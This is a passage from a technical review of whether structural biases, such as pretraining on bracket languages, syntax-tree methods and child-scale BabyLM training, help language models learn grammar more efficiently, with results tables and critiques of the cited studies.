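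In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested whether nested or crossing brackets better prepare a network for Wikipedia text. Before training them on Wikipedia text, they trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a billion tokens of nested brackets, crossing brackets, random tokens, or random tokens in which every block of ten appears twice. Crossing brackets led to the best perplexity in English, Japanese and Basque, followed by nested brackets, repeated blocks and random tokens. The typical distance between an opening bracket and its partner was the same in both bracket languages, so distance does not explain the difference between them. Making 1% of the brackets in the nested language cross improved perplexity by 5 points on average, and making 10% cross improved it by 9.

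If models struggled mainly because text doesn't mark its phrases, training first on nested brackets should have helped more than training first on the crossing language, which had no phrases. From the crossing language, a model could learn only that each opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and how far away it tends to be. However, the experiment measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show whether either language improved the models' grammar.

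### Which artificial languages help

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025, not the group that built the SG suites) proposed two conditions for a useful artificial language. Its dependencies, whether nested or crossing, should resemble those of natural language. A Transformer should also be able to learn its rule in a form that still works on strings longer than those in training. To test the second condition, they used C-RASP, the small counting-based programming language whose programs can all run on a Transformer.

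Shuffled brackets pass this test because a program can check each type separately by counting. Nested brackets of several types fail it. Suppose the first half of a string consists of n opening brackets and the second half closes them. To check the second half, a program needs the type of every opening bracket, which is an amount of information proportional to n. A C-RASP program can carry over only an amount that grows with the logarithm of n.

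Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on about 665 million tokens of web text. They chose the best length of first stage for each bracket or copying language, and used 500 steps for the controls. The last column shows how many steps of text training each step of the first stage replaced:

| First stage | C-RASP | Loss | BLiMP | Steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 | 71.0 | |
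| Dyck, one type | yes | 3.760 | 71.7 | 3.01 |
| Dyck, 64 types | no | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.57 |
| Shuffled Dyck, 64 types | yes | 3.741 | 71.8 | 7.15 |
| Copying, as in 123123 | no | 3.792 | 71.4 | −0.25 |
| Random numbers | | 3.798 | 71.2 | −5.97 |
| More web text | | 3.754 | 71.0 | 6.65 |

A loss of 3.780 corresponds to a perplexity of about 44, and 3.741 to about 42. Shuffled brackets did best, as the hypothesis predicts, but the other rows support it less well. Nested brackets of 64 types, which fail the C-RASP test, reached almost the same loss, although they needed a longer first stage. Brackets of one type, which meet both conditions, did worse. Hu and colleagues also matched the depths of their bracket languages, and their published generator stops at a depth of 16. The argument about n brackets doesn't apply at a fixed depth, so the theory describes their training data only loosely.

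Training first on ordinary web text replaced nearly as many later training steps as training first on shuffled brackets. Part of the saving may therefore come from the two-stage schedule, in which the learning rate rises from a low value twice. The gains on BLiMP were under one point, about the size of the variation between runs without a first stage. The evidence that the bracket language's rule itself affects the loss is better. Hu and colleagues generated strings that imitated the language's short-range statistics but ignored its rule, and training on these first helped less.

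Their best-known result comes from a model with a billion parameters. Trained only on web text, it used 1.63 billion tokens. When it trained first on 0.03 billion tokens of shuffled brackets, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. At the end of the run, its loss was only about 0.6% lower than without the brackets. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a model with slightly lower loss can reach the same level with many fewer tokens.

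### A generator based on linguistic theory

Brackets capture little of what linguists say about sentences. Mita and colleagues based a generator, MP-Struct, on the Minimalist Program, Chomsky's theory that a few general operations build every sentence. The generator uses three of them:

- *Merge* joins two items into a phrase.
- *Agree* copies a feature such as "plural" from the subject to the part of the clause that carries tense.
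- *Move* copies a phrase to a higher position further left and leaves a *trace* in its old place, as when *what* moves to the front of *What did she see?*

MP-Struct then writes out the tree with its labels, features and traces, but without words. In simplified form, a clause shaped like *The keys open a door* would be:

```
[TP [DP:plural D N] T:plural [VP trace V [DP:singular D N]]]
```

TP is the clause, T is tense, and DP is what earlier trees called a noun phrase. The trace shows where the subject started.

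Mita and colleagues trained billion-parameter models for 500 steps on artificial data and then for 25,000 steps on web text, with three random seeds for each condition. They used the same two measures of efficiency as Hu and colleagues:

steps saved per extra step = (y₁ − y₂) / x

efficiency gain = 1 − (y₂ + x) / y₁

Here y₁ is the number of text steps in the ordinary run, x is the number of extra steps on artificial data, and y₂ is the number of text steps after which the prepared model matches the ordinary model's final loss. MP-Struct saved 15.3 steps per extra step. With y₁ = 25,000 and x = 500, that gives

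y₂ = 25,000 − 15.3 × 500 = 17,350

1 − (17,350 + 500) / 25,000 = 0.286

or about 29% fewer steps in total. The full results were:

| First stage | BLiMP | Steps saved per extra step | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | | |
| Dyck, one type | 75.9 | none | none |
| Shuffled Dyck | 76.4 | 15.6 | 29% |
| MP-Struct | 75.5 | 15.3 | 29% |
| MP-Struct Core | 76.4 | 16.2 | 31% |

Training first on data from the full generator saved as many steps as training first on shuffled brackets, and removing any of the generator's three operations made the final loss worse. But the full generator left the BLiMP score essentially unchanged, which is surprising because its data contain explicit agreement and movement, both of which BLiMP tests. The model seems to have learned to predict text sooner without learning more grammar.

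The last row, MP-Struct Core, is a simplified version of the generator, and it challenges Hu and colleagues' hypothesis. In a shuffled string such as `( [ ( ] )`, the closing round bracket could belong to either of two open ones. MP-Struct Core avoids this ambiguity with *landmarks*, special tokens that mark which layer of the clause a bracket belongs to. Each landmark must come directly before its bracket. According to Mita and colleagues, C-RASP cannot express this kind of relation between two positions, so the language fails the second condition.

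It still did at least as well as shuffled brackets, which shows that C-RASP is not a requirement. This does not show that landmarks are better, because the difference between 16.2 and 15.6 is much smaller than the variation of about 3 between seeds. In a closer comparison, Core reached a lower loss than a random mixture of the same kinds of brackets without landmarks. Mita and colleagues point out that the landmarks also enlarge the vocabulary, which could explain some of the difference in loss.

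Mita and colleagues then trained the models on altered English, using three of the "impossible" versions from Kallini and colleagues' study. English with locally scrambled words was harder for all the models to learn than normal English, and none had trouble with a marker placed four words after its verb. The models differed only on reversed text. The model prepared with shuffled brackets learned reversed English about as easily as normal English, but the one prepared with MP-Struct had clearly more difficulty with it. A shuffled bracket string has much the same structure in both directions, whereas movement in MP-Struct always goes to the left. The bias from MP-Struct is therefore towards one direction rather than towards phrase structure in general. It might be a handicap in a language such as Japanese, where verbs follow their objects, but the study tested only English.

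### Lower loss without better grammar

Other artificial data with no resemblance to grammar can also lower the loss. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, prepared small GPT-2 models with four kinds of data:

- strings generated from the rules of a human-annotated collection of English news, with arbitrary numbers in place of words
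- cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its neighbours
- piano music, written as a sequence of notes and pauses
- protein sequences

They then trained the models on English, Dutch and Chinese text. The grammar strings, the music and the less noisy of two sets of automata lowered the loss most clearly. Under the best conditions, the models matched the ordinary model with only about 60% of the usual tokens. The weights of these models also changed less during text training, which suggests they had started closer to a good solution.

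The benefit did not carry over to linguistic benchmarks. In all three languages, artificial data had an average effect close to zero and never raised scores on syntax tests by more than two percentage points. These results are the most direct test of whether tree-structured strings teach grammar, since the rules behind one set of strings came from real English trees. An extra first stage on English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any artificial data did, and it raised average benchmark scores by 1.2 to 1.3 points. Even a first stage on random numbers lowered the loss slightly, so some of the drop in loss from artificial data probably has nothing to do with structure.

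Much larger models show a similar split. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four text collections. Training first on shuffled brackets raised the average score on ten tests of reading, science and everyday reasoning by at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations of model size and text collection. BLiMP scores also rose in nine combinations, but only one gain exceeded the ordinary fluctuation during training.

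The models did improve, in all twelve combinations, at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that brackets teach a model to find a particular earlier item, as it must when it matches a closing bracket to an opening one. They tested this with other first stages at 3 billion parameters. The figures are changes in points compared with no first stage:

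| First stage | Ten general tests | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 |

Predicting a cell in an automaton requires a model to look back at the same place in the previous state, but it involves no nesting. Removing duplicates, a task from *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), requires only a record of which items have already appeared. The explanation fits these results, and it may also be why crossing brackets worked better than nested ones in Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's experiments. But it rests on only four tasks, and most of the models were trained only once.

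The general gains lasted as training continued. On one text collection, a 3-billion-parameter model trained first on artificial structured data scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without this first stage scored 62.0 after 84 billion. For 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but positive at every checkpoint.

### Compared with more text or better starting weights

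Training first on artificial data uses computing time that could go to natural text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, gave every model the same total computation and varied how much of it went to artificial data. Using any of it for brackets or automata never improved the prediction of natural text. This held for a model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, and also when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the alternative was to train on them again.

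Adding the first stage to the usual training did help models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens. Artificial data therefore seem most useful when text is scarce and computation is plentiful.

Stern and colleagues also found that the gain can depend on how researchers choose the initial random weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) had reported that automata worked better than web text as a first stage. When Stern and colleagues reproduced one of its experiments, the first stage lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then drew the initial token vectors from a narrower range of values, which alone lowered the ordinary model's perplexity by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata vanished. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which tested more natural languages and ways of splitting text into tokens,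 also found that the gains depended heavily on the run and setup.

These results make the savings reported by Hu and colleagues and by Mita and colleagues less convincing, since neither group varied the initial weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary them either, so their gains might also shrink against better initial weights. Stern and colleagues saw no gain on general benchmarks in their 881-million-parameter model, but they used different tests and training methods, so the two studies do not settle the question.

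It is also unclear how much a model keeps from the first stage of training. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, models began to get worse at predicting the artificial data as soon as they switched to natural text. Mixing the artificial data into every batch prevented this, but did not clearly make the models better at predicting text. A model that loses the artificial language may still keep some of what it learned from it. Hu and colleagues identified the half of a model's attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training on text, the model did much better with only those heads than with a random half. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models first on steps of formal logical proofs, and found that differences between the models' layers persisted through 100 billion tokens of text.

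### Practising operations on syntax trees

Structured training can also come after ordinary pretraining and use real sentences. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) suspected that pretrained models encode a good deal of syntax but have had little training in using it. They further trained Google's T5 to carry out artificial operations on dependency trees.

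Each example has a sentence and an instruction that assigns operations to grammatical relations. For *Mary saw a cat*, with an operation assigned to the object, the model might have to produce:

| Operation on the object | Output |
|---|---|
| Reverse | a cat Mary saw |
| Bracket | Mary saw ( obj a cat ) |
| Leave out | Mary saw |

There were 14 operations, and one instruction could cover up to 20 relations. An automatic parser produced trees for 2.1 million sentences, which a program used to compute the correct answers. The model was not given these trees, so it had to infer that *a cat* is the object to follow the instruction.

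Lindemann and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on real tasks with only 100 examples each. One was to turn active sentences into passive ones, and another was *chunking*, which divides a sentence into simple phrases, as in *(NP Mary) (VP saw) (NP a cat)*. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right:

| Extra training before fine-tuning | Passive | Chunking |
|---|---|---|
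| None | 40.2 | 34.4 |
| Writing out dependency trees | 45.0 | 39.9 |
| One operation for the whole sentence | 46.8 | 45.3 |
| Different operations for different relations | 57.9 | 53.8 |

Learning to use trees helped much more than learning to produce them, which helped a little. These gains are far larger than those from brackets, but the test tasks closely resemble the initial training, and the fine-tuning datasets are very small.

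Results were mixed on translating sentences into logical formulas, where the test sentences had structures missing from the training data. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 79.8% on sentences with deeper nesting, but fell from 81.4% to 47.6% on sentences with gaps in new positions. The overall improvement, from 77.6% to 79.3%, was within the variation between runs.

Lindemann and colleagues also looked for the mechanism and found attention heads that, for a word with a given grammatical relation, attend to the part of the instruction about that relation. Blocking these heads' access to the instruction made the fine-tuned model worse at passives than blocking random heads did, so the model was reusing what it had learned in the extra training. The extra training had not improved performance on a third task, rewriting sentences to emphasise the verb, and on that task blocking these heads did no more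 damage than blocking random ones.

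## Do these biases let models learn from as little text as a child hears?

Structural bias should matter most when training text is scarce, because ten million words will include only a few sentences that contradict a wrong grammatical rule, while trillions will include many.

### How much a child hears

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five vary widely. Yang and colleagues collect three: 15 to 55 million (Hart and Risley, 1992), 10 to 35 million (Gilkerson and colleagues, 2017) and 6 to 60 million (Frank, 2023). A large language model trains on trillions of words. If a child hears 30 million words by age five, one trillion words is about 33,000 times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude and reports that the models still do worse than people on many tests.

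Most of the experiments with syntax trees used 40 million words of news, which falls within the range of these estimates, so trees improved scores on the SG suites with roughly as many words as a child hears. But news is written for adults, and the SG suites were not designed to test the rules that linguists think children could not learn from their input.

### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark around four such rules and called it PoSH-Bench, after the poverty-of-the-stimulus hypothesis. Like BLiMP, it consists of minimal pairs:

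| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | What did the girl see that he likes? | What did the girl see whether he likes? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

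The last rule is that English speakers can shorten *want to* to *wanna*, but not when the question word is the understood subject of the next verb. *Who do you want to laugh?* asks which person should laugh, so *who* is understood as coming between *want* and *to*, which blocks the contraction. No one tells children that *Who do you wanna laugh?* is wrong, yet by about age four they judge such sentences as adults do.

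The four rules divide into nine subcategories with 500 pairs each. The training text comes in sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller sets, about three quarters of the words are transcribed speech, such as conversations with children and film subtitles, and the rest is simple writing such as children's stories.

Yang and colleagues also made versions of those three sets without the sentences that could teach two of the rules directly. For questions, they removed sentences like *Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?*, where the auxiliary at the front cannot have come from the relative clause. These make up about 0.22% of the largest set, or roughly 25,000 of its 11.6 million sentences. For binding, they removed sentences with a reflexive like *herself* after at least two other nouns or pronouns, which make up 0.067%. In a manual check of 1,000 remaining sentences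 with a reflexive, only six could still teach the binding rule directly. The other two rules have no such sentences to remove.

The researchers trained Transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models, with three random seeds for each neural network. The percentages below are for Transformers, except in the last column. Guessing would give 50%:

| Rule | 10M words, decisive sentences removed | 50M words, decisive sentences removed | 100M words, nothing removed | 5-gram model, 10M words, decisive sentences removed |
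|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 |
| Average | 63.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 60.4 |

As Yang and colleagues stress, Transformers scored above chance on all four rules with only 10 million words and no decisive sentences. But a 5-gram model averaged only three points lower, even though it uses only the previous four words and so cannot apply a rule about phrases of arbitrary length. It matched the Transformer on *wanna* and beat it on questions. At this scale, much of the Transformer's success could come from familiar short word sequences. The evidence that it learned more than these is strongest on islands, where it led the 5-gram model by ten points.

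More text helped with every rule except question formation, the rule McCoy and colleagues tested, where the Transformer's score drifted towards chance. The architecture can represent this rule, since GPT-2, which has the same design, scored 78.7% on questions after training on 40 gigabytes of text. So the Transformer trained on 100 million words failed because of its training data or a bias towards other rules.

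The binding score has a similar problem. After training on 100 million words, the Transformer was right on 91.1% of the pairs that test whether *herself* refers to someone in the same clause (see the table above). A model can pass many of these by matching the reflexive to the nearest noun. The Transformer was right on only 55.1% of the pairs that require a structural rule, such as a choice between *himself* and *herself* at the end of *The girl said that the boy who saw the woman likes …*, where the nearest noun is the wrong match. Even GPT-2 reached only 59.4% on these.

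GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine subcategories and above 95% on seven, which shows that the test items are sound and that a model with vastly more training can solve them. Its score is not strictly comparable with the others, because Yang and colleagues asked it which of the two sentences was grammatical instead of comparing the probabilities it assigned to each.

### Do the decisive sentences matter?

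Removing the decisive sentences did not lower the Transformers' average scores. With 10 million words, the average was 63.6% without them and 60.3% with them. With 50 million, the averages were 69.0% and 66.9%. Much of this difference comes from *wanna*, whose scores varied greatly between seeds. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing many other questions made the remaining ones with *wanna* relatively more frequent.

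For binding, it is reasonable to conclude that the models learned from indirect evidence, as Ahuja and colleagues' and Qin and colleagues' networks did with artificial sentences. The Transformers improved with more text even though the decisive sentences were missing. For questions, the result shows very little. The models were close to chance even when trained with the decisive sentences, so they had no knowledge that filtering could remove.

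The kind of text also made a difference. Transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia averaged 66.1%, compared with 74.7% for the child-oriented text. Most of that gap comes from *wanna*, which hardly ever occurs in an encyclopedia. On questions, the models trained on Wikipedia did better, at 60.4% compared with 51.9%. Wikipedia's sentences average about 23 words, compared with 8 or 9 in the child-oriented text, so they probably include more of the nested clauses that Qin and colleagues found necessary for learning the phrase rule.

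In the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children's accuracy on questions was 38% between the ages of about three and four and a half, and 80% in the following year or so. On binding, it rose from 57.5% at four to 89.4% at six. The Transformers were still at 73.1% on binding after 100 million words, more than most estimates of what a child has heard by six. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the children had to produce questions or act out sentences with toys, while the models compared two strings. But the models' scores on questions did not improve abruptly as the children's did.

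### Adding a bias at child scale

Yang and colleagues then tested three biases to see whether they would close this gap. All the models were small Transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained for ten passes over the 10-million-word set:

- A first stage of 2,000 steps on shuffled brackets, which gives a weak bias towards matching items across a distance.
- Tree-planting, Yoshida and colleagues' method of training an attention head to follow a dependency tree.
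- A *recency bias* that fades during training. It imitates the "less is more" hypothesis of the psychologist Elissa Newport (1990), which holds that young children's limited memory helps them learn grammar by keeping them focused on short stretches of speech.

The recency bias subtracts a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word:

new score = ordinary score − r^t · d

where d is how many positions back the word is, t is the number of the current pass over the text, and r is 0.6. For a word ten positions back, the penalty is 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the first pass, which cuts its weight to about 1/400 of what it would have been relative to the current word. By the tenth pass, the penalty is only 0.06 and lowers the weight by about 6%. The model thus starts out with a very short memory, which grows until it works almost like an ordinary Transformer.

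The biases improved scores on three general grammar benchmarks: BLiMP; Zorro, which uses only words that children are likely to hear; and SCaMP, which has versions with plausible and implausible sentences. Tree-planting helped most on all three, followed by the recency bias.

On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller, and no bias helped with all four rules. Tree-planting did best on binding and question formation but did not help with islands. This is surprising because islands are defined by the phrase structure that contains the gap, so trees might be expected to help most there. Combining the bracket stage with the recency bias did improve performance on islands.

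Yang and colleagues suggest that learners may need several biases at once, or that a different implementation might work better, such as a Transformer Grammar, which they did not test. Both are possible, but there are simpler reasons for caution. The three methods differed in more than their bias. The tree-planted model trained on separate sentences, which may itself help on tests made of separate sentences, and the model with the recency bias read text in pieces of at most 32 tokens. The experiment also used only 10 million words, and with that much text the ordinary model was barely above chance on questions and binding. A bias might help more once a model has enough text to learn the relevant words and constructions.

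The tree-planted model also relied on trees from spaCy, an automatic parser trained on human-annotated sentences that are not included in the model's word count. A child has no such parser, so even a large gain would have shown only that knowing the trees helps, not that a learner could find them from ten million words.

### The BabyLM challenges

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best model they can on 10 million words (the *Strict-Small* track) or 100 million words (the *Strict* track). The organisers restrict little besides the amount of text, so a model with built-in syntax can compete with any other. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, reviewed the best systems of the first three years, and Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, reported the 2025 results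 for the organisers. In 2025 there were separate prizes for language tasks and for resemblance to human readers and learners:

| Year and track | Winner | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, both tracks | ELC-BERT | Each layer receives a combination of the outputs of all earlier layers |
| 2024, both tracks | GPT-BERT | The model learns both to fill in missing words and to predict the next word |
| 2025, 10M words, language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Training hides the words that the model finds hardest to predict |
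| 2025, 10M words, human-likeness | MoEP | Several specialised sub-networks share the work |
| 2025, 100M words, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | The model learns to restore text in which many words are hidden |
| 2025, 100M words, human-likeness | CLASS-IT | Further training on instructions and answers |

None of these models trains on syntax trees or has a component designed to build them. The 2025 challenge also had a track in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback. The track's winner, BLM, wrote story endings and learned from the larger model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity.

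Some researchers tried syntactic or other linguistic biases. The organisers list linguistic bias as one of eleven approaches in the 2025 entries, and StructFormer, a 2023 entry, raised grammar scores only slightly. But Charpentier and colleagues conclude that changes to the training objective or the general architecture worked best. The most popular approach was less effective. It was *curriculum learning*, which presents text in a chosen order, such as from simple to complex.

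The scoring is part of the reason. Besides BLiMP, the 2025 language tasks included world knowledge, tracking objects that people move between boxes, and several kinds of text classification. Better syntax would directly improve only some of these. The winning ideas also improved grammar scores more than trees usually do. According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-BERT scored 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, compared with 75% for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same amount. In the earlier experiments on 40 million words of news, tree-based losses and Pushdown Layers raised BLiMP scores by two to six points. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, and two thirds of GPT-BERT's training text came from other educational sources.

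Bazin and colleagues also found that models that fill in missing words, using the text on both sides, generally scored higher on BLiMP than models that predict the next word. They question whether the fill-in models are a good comparison for children, because people also have to produce sentences.

Progress has been uneven. In 2025, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT, an earlier winner, under the new rules and used it as a baseline. In the 100-million-word track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while that year's winner scored 58.4 and GPT-2 55.4. With 10 million words, the 2025 winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3.

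Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced the same two tracks and a new one that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. Papers on individual entries give an early and incomplete picture of the 2026 round. *URCHIN* (2026) describes a network whose units communicate in brief spikes, loosely like neurons. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model that learns how to divide words into pieces, and *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving* (2026) describes an attempt to keep any of the three languages from falling behind. None of these ideas is a bias towards phrase structure.

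### What the small models say about children

Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in ways that resemble human learning. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer has consistently reached human performance on any of the syntactic benchmarks they reviewed. GPT-BERT scored 86% on BLiMP, which is close to the 88.6% of individual human judges but well below the 96.4% of their majority vote.

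They also point out that the word limits understate how much text the models process. A system that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The first two challenges did not limit repetition. Since 2025, the organisers have capped the total, including repeats, at 100 million words in the smaller track and one billion in the larger, partly because dozens of repetitions are implausible for a child and partly because teams with more computers could run more passes.

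Most of the gain in BLiMP scores came early. Scores improved less between 10 and 100 million words than one would expect from ten times the text, and phenomena that were hard at 10 million words mostly remained hard at 100 million. The proportion of speech in the training text had no consistent effect. Bazin and colleagues argue that if models learned as children do, training them on the kind of language children hear should help. They conclude that models and children learn in different ways.

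One of the challenge's tests, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, directly measures whether a model tends to rely on a surface property, such as whether *the* comes before *a*, or a syntactic one, such as whether the main verb ends in *-ing*. In 2023, the winning model trained on 100 million words relied slightly more on syntactic properties, but most entries, including the winner trained on 10 million words, relied more on surface ones.

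Bazin and colleagues infer that current models neither refute nor confirm the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The evidence supports this if the conclusion is limited to models trained on no more natural text than a child hears, since Transformers have learned the phrase rule from artificial sentences.

### Dependency or constituency structure as a first stage

If structure does help at this scale, it would be useful to know which kind. Ju, Bu and colleagues, in *Dependency-Based and Constituency-Based Inductive Biases for BabyLM*, compared the two by training models first on trees with the words removed, and then on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They parsed Wikipedia automatically and turned each tree into a sequence of arbitrary numbers. In simplified form, *The keys are lost* would become:

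| What the numbers stand for | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Constituency: a matching pair for each phrase | 7 2 2 9 9 7 |
| Dependency links: a matching pair for each link | 5 5 8 8 3 3 |
| Dependency depth: one number for each level of the tree | 4 6 1 6 |

In the first row, 7 marks the start and end of the sentence, 2 marks the noun phrase, and 9 marks the verb phrase. In the second, the pairs link *The* to *keys*, *keys* to *are*, and *are* to *lost*. In the last, *keys* and *lost* share a number because both depend directly on *are*. This last encoding contains much less information than the others because it leaves out both the links and the order of the levels.

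For comparison, they also used random numbers and artificial nested pairs that did not come from real sentences. All the models were the size of the smallest GPT-2 and trained for 5,000 steps on a billion tokens of such data before reading any English:

| First stage | BLiMP | Additional grammar tests | Tracking objects | Inflecting invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 66.5 | 54.0 | 13.6 | 65.5 |
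| Artificial nested pairs | 69.0 | 58.6 | 15.4 | 39.0 |
| Constituency | 70.3 | 57.8 | 14.4 | 37.0 |
| Dependency links | 70.7 | 60.4 | 26.3 | 44.0 |
| Dependency depth | 69.4 | 60.1 | 26.2 | 49.0 |

Both dependency encodings gave lower perplexity than constituency trees. Ju and colleagues suggest this is because dependency trees sometimes contain crossing links, and Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had found crossing brackets more useful than nested ones. But the depth encoding has no pairs that could cross, and its perplexity was almost the same as the other dependency encoding's. The benefit may come from something simpler that both encodings share.

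The four structured versions score within 1.7 points of one another on BLiMP. Each has only one score, and ordinary variation between runs could easily produce differences of that size. Trees from real sentences beat artificial nesting by only 1.2 points, so there is little sign that the models learned anything specific to English syntax. They also did much worse than the random-number model at inflecting invented words the way people do.

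The main gap in the design is that no model skipped the first stage. Ju and colleagues' claim that structured data helped therefore rests on a comparison with models first trained on random numbers, which could have made those models worse. Hu and colleagues' study of artificial languages did include a model that skipped the first stage, and its loss was slightly better than that of a model first trained on random numbers. Ju and colleagues' experiment also doesn't test learning from as little text as a child hears. In the depth encoding, each number stands for one word, so a billion numbers represent the structure of ten times as much text as the model later read.

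### Languages with little text

The practical case for structural bias is clearest for languages that will never have trillions of words online. In *Syntactic Inductive Bias in Transformer Language Models*, Gessler and Schneider (2023) pretrained BERT-style models of Uyghur, Wolof, Maltese, Coptic and Ancient Greek with methods that use syntax trees. The results were uneven, and in most cases the trees helped surprisingly little.

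Languages with little text usually also have few of the annotated sentences that parsers need for training. Prompting a large model is not yet a good substitute, since the best system in the *AfriSUD* tests on African languages got only about 59% of words fully right.

It is unclear how much such errors matter. The small errors of good English parsers made little difference to Zhao and colleagues' dependency-based model, but in Sartran and colleagues' experiments, systematically wrong trees led to lower SG scores than no trees. A parser that gets four words in ten wrong falls somewhere between these cases.

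A model that needed trees for only a little of its text would avoid the problem. Nandi and colleagues saw some improvement in English with trees for only 1% of their 40 million words, or about 400,000 words. That is less than half the size of the annotated news collection on which Dyer and colleagues trained the first recurrent neural network grammars. Annotating 400,000 words by hand takes years, but it is realistic for a language with a community of linguists. However, Nandi and colleagues trained on all 40 million words of ordinary text, and many languages have far less.

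A model can be trained first on brackets, trained first on a related language, or left to find its own trees. None of these methods needs a parser, but so far they have brought only small or unreliable gains on grammar tests.

*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers better material for testing these options. It collects text suited to child-scale training in 45 languages, with tests and ordinary baseline models for each. The best-supported languages have 100 million words, while others have 10 million or 1 million. Bazin and colleagues note that the smallest collections consist almost entirely of transcribed speech. Such text is closer to what children hear but harder to parse, because annotated trees come mostly from written sentences and conversation is full of fragments and interruptions.

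## Do syntax trees help on tasks other than judging grammar?

If explicit trees give a model a better representation of a sentence, the model should also get better at translating it or working out what follows from it. The few experiments that tested this with syntactic language models found modest effects, such as better summaries from plain tree sequences and gains of about one point on text classification from GiLT's graphs. Earlier research on the question used encoders that turn a sentence into a vector without generating text.

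### Networks shaped like trees

A *Tree-LSTM*, a design from 2015, builds up a sentence phrase by phrase, as McCoy and colleagues' tree-shaped encoders do, but with an LSTM's memory cells. In a binary tree, each part of a phrase has a memory vector c and an output vector h, and the network combines the left and right parts like this:

f_l = σ(W_l [h_l, h_r] + b_l)

f_r = σ(W_r [h_l, h_r] + b_r)

c = f_l ⊙ c_l + f_r ⊙ c_r + i ⊙ c̃

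h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

Here [h_l, h_r] is the two output vectors joined end to end, the matrices W and vectors b are learned, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gates f_l and f_r set how much of each part's memory to keep. The network also computes new content c̃ from both parts, a gate i that sets how much of c̃ to add, and a gate o that sets how much of the memory to pass on.

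Suppose one memory cell records grammatical number, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular. In *The keys to the cabinet*, the cell might hold 0.9 for *The keys* and −0.8 for *to the cabinet*. If the forget gates are f_l = 0.95 and f_r = 0.1, the input gate is i = 0.2, and the new content is 0.5, the cell's value for the whole phrase is (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.1 × −0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.875, so the phrase is still marked as plural.

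Tree-shaped encoders rarely beat LSTMs by much, though they seemed the more principled choice. Bowman, Manning and Potts suggested in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures* (2015) that LSTMs might be learning to use tree structure on their own. They tested this with an artificial logical language of six invented words plus *and*, *or* and *not*. Given two sentences, the network had to name the logical relation between them, for example that *p3* entails *p3 or p2*. The tree encoders used brackets in the sentences to build their trees, while the LSTM read the brackets as ordinary symbols.

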